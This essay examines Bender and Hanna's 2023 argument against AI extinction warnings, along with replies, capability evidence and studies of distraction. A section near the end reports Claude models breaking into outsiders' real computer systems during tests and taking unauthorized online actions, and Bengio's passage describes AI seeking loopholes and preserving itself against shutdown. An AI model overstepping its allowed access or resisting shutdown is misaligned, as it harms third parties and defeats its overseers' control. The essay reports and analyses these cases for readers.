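# Bender and Hanna's 2023 Scientific American article against AI extinction warnings

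## What the article argued and the dispute it joined

On August 12, 2023, Scientific American published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Bender and Hanna argued that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are hype, that they distract regulators from the damage AI systems already do, and that they suit the companies building those systems. Several hundred researchers and executives had signed such a warning less than three months earlier.

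Bender is a professor at the University of Washington, where she works on computational linguistics and the social effects of language technology. In 2021 she co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a much-cited paper on the ethical problems of large language models. These systems, which include the models behind ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The parrot is a program that picks likely next words without knowing what they mean. One of her co-authors, Timnit Gebru, was helping to lead Google's work on AI ethics at the time, and Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire her. Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit. Hanna directs research there and studies the labor that goes into AI training data. She is also a former Google employee, according to *Finding an Alternate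 Way Forward with AI* in Communications of the ACM.

### Two communities that overlap

Bender and Hanna belong to AI ethics, the research and advocacy community that works mainly on harms AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination, surveillance and wage theft. They wrote against AI safety, the community that works mainly on catastrophic and existential risk from more capable AI. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, though in this dispute the term mostly means extinction.

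Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe and challenge the stereotypes of the AI ethics and AI safety camps. Stereotypically, people in AI ethics see AI's harms as symptoms of existing prejudice and inequality, treat the problem as social, and think the excitement about recent systems is unjustified. People in AI safety fear a powerful system whose goals do not match human interests, treat the problem as technical, and think the excitement is justified. Even the camps' names are misleading, because a view about what people owe to future generations is a view in ethics, and someone who suffers discrimination from a police algorithm has a safety problem.

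Some of the differences between AI safety and AI ethics are real, though. Bristow and colleagues treat the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the most basic disagreements. People in AI safety generally expect that continued progress will eventually produce systems nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider this negligibly likely, if not impossible, for the foreseeable future. Much of the quarrel over money, urgency and good faith follows from this disagreement. The fields also have different values. AI safety research leans utilitarian and counts the interests of future people, while AI ethics prioritizes those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

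Still, both communities think technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, and both want robust regulation, often through the same policies. Bristow and colleagues call them "two overlapping communities" in a 2024 conference abstract. Their longer paper also includes people who fit neither label, such as accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and open-source developers.

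The labels still appear in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), where "alignment," the study of how to match AI to human values, is sometimes a third camp. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs transparency research in AI ethics with interpretability research in AI safety because both address the fact that outsiders cannot see how a model reaches its output.

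Bender rejects the idea that the dispute is a split within one group. Bristow and colleagues cite her July 2023 post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical," for the charges that AI safety has its roots in eugenics and contains nothing of value. The August article is narrower. In it, Bender and Hanna criticize the evidence behind the warnings and the way companies use them, without discussing the history of ideas.

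### The quarrel of 2023

The tension was several years old when a public letter brought it into the newspapers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and more than 31,000 others eventually did too. It opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and the first source it cites for that claim is "Stochastic Parrots."

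Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to the letter within days in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that alarm and hype overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. That was too strong, since the letter did mention the loss of jobs and the prospect of machines filling information channels with "propaganda and untruth".

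Besides finding talk of digital minds inaccurate, Gebru and colleagues objected that it credits the machine with agency and so shifts responsibility away from its builders. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and answer for what their products put out. The August article makes many of the same points, but it adds an attack on AI research papers and leaves out longtermism.

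Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that a citation meant only that the cited authors endorsed that one sentence (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023). This was a weak defense, because they rejected the phrase "human-competitive intelligence" in that very sentence. But the citation had some basis, since Bender and her co-authors had warned that programs made to mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms," in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog a week before the letter. The institute also answered that it cared about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and effects on labor, Fox Business reported (*Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, 2023).

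Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, did not fit well into either camp. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen existential threats, for example by influencing decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She still objected to the letter's use of her work, and told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks." Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, was also cited and stood by the letter.

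On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records the exchange that Bender and Hanna later used. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that Altman might have meant jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do "significant harm to the world," and added, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Bender and Hanna describe this as an allusion to extinction. That is a fair reading given the statement Blumenthal had just quoted, but Altman did not mention extinction in his answer.

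Two weeks later, on May 30, Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the same day, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bender and Hanna call the signatories "industry leaders," which is only partly right. The list begins with two university professors, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, say it includes more than 100 AI professors.

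In June an editorial in the journal Nature, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and objected that such talk lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate on regulation. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the historian Matthew Connelly, its current director, wrote a reply. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their sharper complaint concerned the burden of proof. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and they doubted that a journal's editors had the expertise to declare this one that unlikely.

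The last event before the article came on July 21, when the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had agreed to the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) on the safety and security of their systems.

### The argument, step by step

The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted the article on the day it came out, and its copy preserves the original wording. Bender and Hanna open with the harms and the accusation against the companies, and give their reasons later. The summary below puts the argument in logical order.

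1. "AI" does not name one thing. It can mean a subfield of computer science, or the techniques from that subfield, most of which now match patterns in large data sets and generate new media from them. In marketing copy it is "magic fairy dust." Bender has not changed her mind about this: the Tech Policy Lab, in *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), quotes her as saying that the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies."

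2. Large language models produce fluent text but neither understand it nor reason. Bender and Hanna compare them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, after the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. The user supplies the meaning, first by phrasing a prompt as a question and then by reading the output as an answer. They assert this step more than they argue it, and write that people who see comprehension in the models do so "purely on faith." Bender makes the case elsewhere, by separating the form of language (the words) from its meaning (what the words are about). She gave a part of a talk to it five weeks later, *ChatGP-why* (2023).

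3. The papers that report more than this are junk science. One example is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence," 155 pages in which Microsoft researchers reported finding intelligence in GPT-4's output. Another is OpenAI's own reporting on GPT-4, with its claim that the company's systems can solve problems absent from their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that claim, because the company will not release or even describe the data. Bender and Hanna also charge that much AI research uses tests without construct validity, the property that a test measures what it is said to measure. A bar exam, for instance, may be a decent test of a law graduate and a poor one of a program that has read a great many bar exams. Their worry about secret data had support outside AI ethics. Marcus told the senators in May that the more of a test there is in a model's training data, the less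 anyone can learn from its score.

4. Extinction warnings rest on those papers. "AI doomers," in Bender and Hanna's phrase, cite this junk instead of research on actual harms. The pause letter bears them out on one point: its authors cite "Sparks" and OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and nothing else, for the claim that current systems are becoming human-competitive at general tasks. For the claim that such systems could endanger humanity, they cite other work, including books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell and a 2022 paper by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. All three predate GPT-4, so none of them can rest on papers about it.

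5. Companies use the warnings to misdirect regulators. The evidence is Altman's signature on the May statement, his Senate testimony, and the July commitments, which Bender and Hanna call "toothless" and describe as "hinting at existential threats over real ones."

6. Policymakers should therefore rely on peer-reviewed scholarship about documented harms, social science included, and discount work from corporate labs and from academic groups that take a disproportionate share of industry money.

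The two sides disagree over three claims in this argument. The capability claim is that language models neither understand nor reason, so dangerous machines are a fantasy. The distraction claim is that extinction warnings distract people, especially regulators, from present harms. The company-interest claim is that the warnings serve the firms that build AI. Bender and Hanna develop this last claim the least. They write of "posturing" and a "science-fiction maneuver" but never explain what a company gains beyond distracted regulators.

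The claims are also more independent than the article suggests. Even a true warning can distract regulators, and a company can still profit from it. A reader could therefore reject the capability claim and accept the other two, or accept the capability claim and doubt that regulators were ever distracted.

### The harms it names

The article gives far more space to other harms than to extinction. Bender and Hanna link automated systems that watch or judge people to wrongful arrests, a growing "surveillance dragnet," routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. They also describe harms from generated or amplified media, including defamation, deepfake pornography, and hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English. They argue that synthetic text sounds authoritative without citing real sources and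 repeats the bigotry in its training data, and that its spread makes trustworthy sources harder to find and harder to trust.

Bender and Hanna write in most detail about harms to workers. They describe management software that subjects employees to ordinary wage theft, and AI companies that take training data from artists and authors without paying them. Gig workers and contractors do the repetitive, often traumatic work of labeling toxic material so that chatbots will not reproduce it, in a worldwide race to the bottom on pay. Employers lay people off from stable jobs and rehire them for less to correct the machine's output. Their example is the Hollywood strikes of summer 2023, when, by their account, studios wanted to buy perpetual rights to AI replicas of actors for a day's wage and to hire writers piecemeal to fix scripts that AI had drafted. Companies selling these systems promote them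 as a remedy for shortages of teachers, affordable health care and legal aid, but Bender and Hanna say this does little for the people in need.

The article closes by listing further harms: the unregulated accumulation of data and computing power, the climate impact of training and running models, damage to the welfare state, and the disempowerment of the poor.

Many of these harms do not involve language models. Police make wrongful arrests based on face recognition, and employers can steal wages using only scheduling or timekeeping software. These examples fit Bender and Hanna's complaint that the term "AI" lumps unlike things together. Most of the harms they list would be real even if they were wrong about what language models can do.

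### The text that readers find today

In February 2024 Scientific American printed a shortened, one-page version of the article, which a library catalog lists as Hanna and Bender (2024), *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. This version has replaced the original on the magazine's website, under the old headline. Most of the changes are cuts, but a few alter the content.

| Passage | August 2023 | February 2024 |
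|---|---|---|
| Closing list of harms | Accumulation of data and computing power, climate costs, damage to the welfare state, disempowerment of the poor, intensified policing | Disempowerment of the poor, intensified policing |
| Last sentence | Keep the focus on "the people hurt by this technology" | Keep the focus on "not using this technology to hurt people" |
| Fault in AI research | Evaluation methods "lack construct validity" | Methods "do not measure what they purport to measure" |
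| Hype around AI firms | "the hype from many AI firms" | "End-of-days hype surrounds many AI firms" |
| What "doomers" neglect | Research on harms that companies are "perpetrating" | No mention |

The harms dropped from the later version's closing list include the industry's electricity use and its hold on data and hardware, both of which grow with the size of the industry. The harms that remain come from particular uses of AI against particular people. The new last sentence also shifts the focus from the victims to the choices of whoever uses the technology. The print title states the claim about distraction, whereas the online title began with the harms. The editing also introduced an error, since the later text calls ChatGPT a "language-learning model."

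### Gaps in the argument

Bender and Hanna argue that extinction warnings have misdirected regulators, but they write little about regulators. Their main evidence is the July commitments, from which they quote the phrase "the most significant sources of AI risks." In the White House text, that phrase introduces biosecurity and cybersecurity, with no mention of extinction. The commitments are also promises by companies. To show that the warnings had diverted officials, Bender and Hanna would have needed evidence of what those officials had been doing before, or would otherwise have done.

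Bender and Hanna do not state or rebut any particular argument for extinction risk. This is partly because the May statement is a single sentence that gives no argument. But two months earlier, the pause letter had listed several books and papers that argue for the risk, in the same footnote as Bender's own paper. Bender and Hanna call the danger a "fantasy" and otherwise rely on their claim that ChatGPT does not understand or reason. That claim alone does not show that machines escaping human control are a fantasy. A reader must also assume that later systems will be no different and that a machine must understand what it is doing to be dangerous, and the article argues for neither assumption.

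## Why safety researchers think the danger is real

Safety researchers reject both of those assumptions. They have mostly answered the versions many critics were voicing in 2023, rather than replying to Bender and Hanna's article point by point. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the May statement, collected the objections he kept hearing and replied to each, first in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and then in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Huw Price returned to the Nature editorial in a longer paper about risk, *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

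### Bengio's case

Bengio shares some of Bender and Hanna's concerns. He had already written about discrimination by AI systems and about a small, unrepresentative group controlling the technology. He had expected AI to take 20 to 100 years to outperform people at a vast array of tasks, but in 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to cut that estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 95% confidence.

Bengio's central argument is that nobody knows how to make a system more capable than people behave as its developers intend. Suppose a company gives a system a goal and written instructions about what it must not do. If the system can't easily reach the goal while obeying the instructions on every reading of them, it has to search for another way, and a capable system is likely to find readings that follow the wording but defeat the purpose. Bengio compares this to lawyers hunting for loopholes. Legislators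 patch the law afterwards, but he doubts that people would get many chances to correct their instructions to a system smarter than the best legal team.

Some goals, such as self-preservation, help a system achieve almost any other goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so even a harmless task could give it a reason to resist. A person could also tell a system to preserve itself, which Bengio considers the most straightforward way for it to become dangerous. Developers would struggle to spot such goals beforehand because they design how a system learns, but what it learns is complex and opaque.

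Companies have strong reasons to build these systems before anyone solves the problem, because they collect the profits while everyone shares the risk, as happened with fossil fuels. Progress could also speed itself up. Bengio argues that this would only require a system that matches the best AI researchers at AI research. Its owner could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and these might produce something far more capable within months.

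In the FAQ he turns all this into a calculation that readers can do for themselves, using four probabilities:

- $P_A$: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman system that a midsize company can afford.
- $P_B$: given that, someone will deliberately set it a catastrophic task.
- $P_C$: given that, someone will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
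- $P_D$: if either of those happens, existing defenses will still protect us.

The risk is then roughly $P_A \times (1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)) \times (1-P_D)$. A fairly unworried reader might give the first statement a 50% chance of being true, the second and third 20% each, and the defenses a 90% chance of holding. That gives 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.1, or just under 2%.

All four inputs are guesses, and the formula treats misuse and misalignment as independent, so the result is no more reliable than the judgment of the person who chose the inputs. But the formula does help show where the two sides disagree. Bender and Hanna call the danger a fantasy, which in effect sets $P_A$ at or near zero, and the other three numbers then hardly matter.

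### How sure a skeptic has to be

Price asks how close to zero a risk must be before people can ignore it. His principle, which he and Connelly had already used against Nature, is that the greater the possible damage, the smaller the risk must be. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had said it was aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

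Price suggests commercial aviation as a better comparison for a technology that might kill everyone. Aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, anyone who dismissed extinction risk based on the capability claim alone would have to be more than 99.99999% sure that the claim holds for future systems as well as present ones.

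One objection is that a rule like this would let any sufficiently frightening story stop anything, however unlikely the story, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging." Price and Bengio both reply that the probabilities under discussion are far from tiny. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. The researchers surveyed worked on AI generally, rather than on safety.

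That reply works only if the estimates are reliable, and Bender and Hanna have some reason to doubt that they are. Researchers who take their view of AI from papers that exaggerate its abilities will overestimate the risk in surveys. Price admits that there are major figures on both sides, and says he isn't taking a side on the risk. But he establishes that the skeptics carry the heavier burden of proof. Whether they can meet it depends on what AI systems can do.

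### What a fact about ChatGPT can settle

Bengio has often heard that AI systems "just predict the next word" or lack true intelligence. He agrees that they don't process information the way people do, but he considers this irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe, because the danger depends on what a system can achieve and what it aims at. He gives the extreme example of a virus, which has almost no intelligence but could still destroy humanity.

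Bengio also complains that people often talk as though AI will stay at its current level. In 2023 he agreed that fundamental pieces were missing, and in 2024 he still thought chatbots reasoned and planned worse than people. But AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could already plan better than people within that game. Bengio guessed that the missing breakthrough might be a way to combine that ability with GPT-4's knowledge and command of language. Bender and Hanna wrote about ChatGPT in 2023 but drew a conclusion about machines in general.

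Bender and Hanna could reply that if a program only imitates text, its skill should be limited to what the text contains, and a bigger program that imitates more text should eventually reach the same limit. This version of the capability claim is much more useful than an argument over the word "understand" because it implies that language models will fail at problems nobody has solved for them.

### A proof that nobody had written down

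In August 2023 there was little evidence on this either way. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4 had seen the answers in training, so Bender and Hanna were right to give the company's reports little weight. A better test would use a question nobody had answered.

AI systems have since answered many such questions. Xu (2026) explains one of them, about a puzzle with switches, to readers of China Science Daily in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule in the puzzle names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches allow about a thousand settings, each extra switch doubles the number, and a few hundred switches allow more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. They knew shortcuts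 that avoid trying every setting, but even with these, the work grew exponentially.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some constant $c$ greater than zero, every method of solving the puzzle with $n$ switches needs time $2^{cn}$. Researchers spent the next 27 years deriving the difficulty of other problems from the hypothesis.

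The hypothesis is false. Anthropic describes how it found this out in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). On October 16, 2026, an internal research version of its Claude model found the core of a faster method without human input, while writing 14 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). The method takes time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

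An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports its result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The exponent is at most a constant times $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. This bound divided by $n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$ that Impagliazzo and Paturi could have chosen.

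Both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People still have to confirm that the file's main theorem is the one they care about. Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's file in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) and found that it states the intended result correctly, with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

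Human experts have also worked through the result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Ryan Williams of MIT recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves to help study OpenAI's proof. According to Xu, OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements, and Impagliazzo called the first version he saw completely unreadable.

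No model could have copied this proof, because nobody had written it. That answers the objection about secret training data without requiring trust in a company. It also answers the objection about construct validity, at least for mathematics, because finding proofs of open problems is what mathematicians do, whereas a bar exam stands in for other skills. The model did draw on a great deal of earlier human work, as mathematicians do, and Anthropic's paper lists 92 references.

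Szeider calculates that on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility, so it speeds up nothing in practice. Fortnow points out that the result gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that P versus NP, the biggest question in his field, remains open, and he doesn't expect AI to find the techniques to solve it on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and that he failed to imagine it would be finding the proofs itself within five years.

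### Longer tasks, and weaker judgment

Mathematics might be a special case, because a computer can check the answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to ordinary technical work. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour has a time horizon of one hour. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

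It is easy to read too much into these test scores. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half the tasks of that length, and success on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier work, such as designing new evaluations for AI systems. When METR asked models to do this, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made their largest gains in coding and mathematics, where software can grade an answer automatically and the model can learn from the grade, but there is no such automatic grade for choosing a promising research direction.

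This matters for Bengio's worry about AI that speeds up AI research, since such research needs both kinds of skill. METR looked for that effect at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders can do little to check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Bender and Hanna's complaint about claims that only a company can check applies here almost unchanged.

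### What Bender's defense still explains

Bender restated her position in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry for an Oxford research encyclopedia. She finished it in January, nine months before the refutation, so she wasn't responding to the mathematics.

Her defense rests partly on her old objection to the term "AI." She now adds that salespeople lump together protein prediction, chess, translation and chatbots, which are separate, purpose-built systems, to create the illusion of one flexible machine. This is still a good reason to ask which system someone means, since one system's success in mathematics is no evidence of how well a police department's face recognition software works. But it is a weaker reason to doubt that language models in particular are flexible. Claude models have now produced new mathematics and, as described below, broken into computer systems. The model that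 did the mathematics may differ a good deal from those used in the break-ins, but they all belong to one line of language models.

Bender also objects that researchers infer abilities such as reasoning from scores on finite sets of test questions, without a theory of how the system produces its answers. She suggests instead that the system models which words tend to follow which, and that the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She connects this to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender argues that people make sense of language by imagining the mind behind it, and do so by reflex even when there isn't one.

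The ELIZA effect explains why a fluent conversation is poor evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't explain the proofs checked in Lean. The effect depends on a human reader supplying the missing meaning, whereas Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Bender also describes the standard check on whether a system works beyond its training examples, which is to test it on data its developers held back, and an open problem is a strict version of that test.

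She could reply that theorem proving is one of the specific tasks the field has always worked on, and that success at it doesn't show that a machine reasons as people do. Both points are fair. Nobody has the kind of theory she asks for, and the weak results on judgment suggest that skill in one area is a poor guide to skill in another. But she would then be defending a narrower claim than the one in the article. Language models may still not understand what they write, but it no longer follows that they can't do difficult things nobody has done before. The article relied on that conclusion to get from ChatGPT's limits to the word "fantasy".

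### Break-ins during safety tests

To be dangerous in the way Bengio argues, a system must be capable and also pursue goals in ways its developers don't want. In 2026, Anthropic published some evidence that its own models do this.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems belonging to outsiders. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's researchers found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth that this search had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

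Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. While the analysis was still under way, it had published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed the company's own security practices, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

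This resembles the loophole problem in Bengio's essay. The models had a goal and a description of the limits, and they interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue. Whether they understood what they were doing made no difference to the people whose systems they entered. The false briefing explains part of the behavior, but perhaps not all of it. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

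The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The testers had given the models hacking tasks and run them without the safeguards in the public versions. Anthropic reported no sign that a model was trying to preserve itself or gain lasting control, and its staff could reconstruct what had happened from the transcripts. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it also planned an independent review by METR. An extinction scenario requires a system that keeps going after people notice and try to stop it, and that defeats them. Bengio's calculation treats this as a question of whether our defenses hold, and four break-ins that ended when the tests did are very little evidence about that.

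## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

The distraction claim is mainly about government. Bender and Hanna wrote that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios." Dylan Baker, an engineer at Hanna's institute, had already made a similar complaint about the May 2023 extinction statement, arguing in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today." Bender made a related point in 2026, telling the BBC that companies' alarming talk about their own products was part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power," according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*.

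Dan Hendrycks, whose organization published the statement, supported addressing both present harms and the risk of extinction. According to Popular Science, he thought it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to care only about them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he named misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked governments to address the risk of extinction at the same time.

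A week later, the Center for AI Safety used its newsletter to back two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group in the AI ethics community. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, whether by infringing copyright or by helping someone make a chemical weapon. The other would let people override an AI system's decisions, which could stop a biased judgment as well as a system pursuing the wrong goal. The endorsement took little effort and doesn't indicate how the organization spent its time, but it shows that some measures would serve both the AI safety and AI ethics communities.

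The same newsletter celebrated a change at the White House. The president's press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, but a few months later the administration's research plan called for work on existential risk. The idea had reached officials by the summer of 2023. The distraction claim is that present harms received less attention as a result.

### Whether attention is scarce

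Some people in AI safety think the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms makes no sense if it is about scarce attention. Newspapers have limited space, but editors don't set aside a fixed amount of it for AI. Nobody complains that stories about incompetent police distract from stories about corrupt police. Readers who care about one problem often want to hear about the other, and coverage of both can grow at the expense of unrelated news.

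On this view, the people who warn of extinction and their critics are really competing for status. If governments act on the warnings, the people who gave them look wise and their critics look foolish. Journalists and officials may then listen more to the first group on every other question about AI, and less to the critics who talk about bias and surveillance. Present harms could get less attention as a result, even if everyone has time to consider both issues.

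The police comparison assumes that both problems exist. If newspapers were full of worries that demons had possessed the police, a campaigner against corruption who was asked about demons in every interview could reasonably call the questions a distraction. Bender and Hanna think they are in this position. If the danger is imaginary, any time spent on it is wasted, even if that time would not have gone to present harms. But this defense makes the distraction claim depend on their claim about AI's capabilities, so it gives someone who thinks Bengio's worries are reasonable no reason to consider time spent on them wasted.

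Some AI researchers who doubt that extinction should be a global priority make a version of this argument that doesn't depend on the capability claim. They point out that a politician who hears a long list of risks will remember only a few. Extinction is likely to be one of them, and it may displace a warning about, say, biased software in mortgage lending. This is plausible and can be checked. If it is right, the policies governments wrote after the 2023 warnings should contain a lot about catastrophe and little about bias.

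### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to turn the complaint into an argument with explicit premises. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
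2. Technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
4. Political leaders focus their bills on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt all four effects. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. AI companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. As for politicians,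 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They reject the second premise because attention to one risk can increase attention to others, but they concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little.

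This reconstruction is easier to refute than what Bender and Hanna wrote. It depends on all four effects, so a critic can defeat it by disproving any one of them. Bender and Hanna's own argument depends mostly on the last two, and they could be right about lawmakers even if the warnings had attracted no investment. The California example is relevant to the claim about lawmakers, but it comes from one state. A veto also comes at the end of the process, so it doesn't show how much time legislators had spent on the bill.

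### What the public worries about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms, citing Bender and Hanna's article as a source for it. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Half the participants in the second study were British, and all the others were American. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

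The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

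Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If extinction warnings distract people, the group that read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings. These are the effects of the extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
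|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
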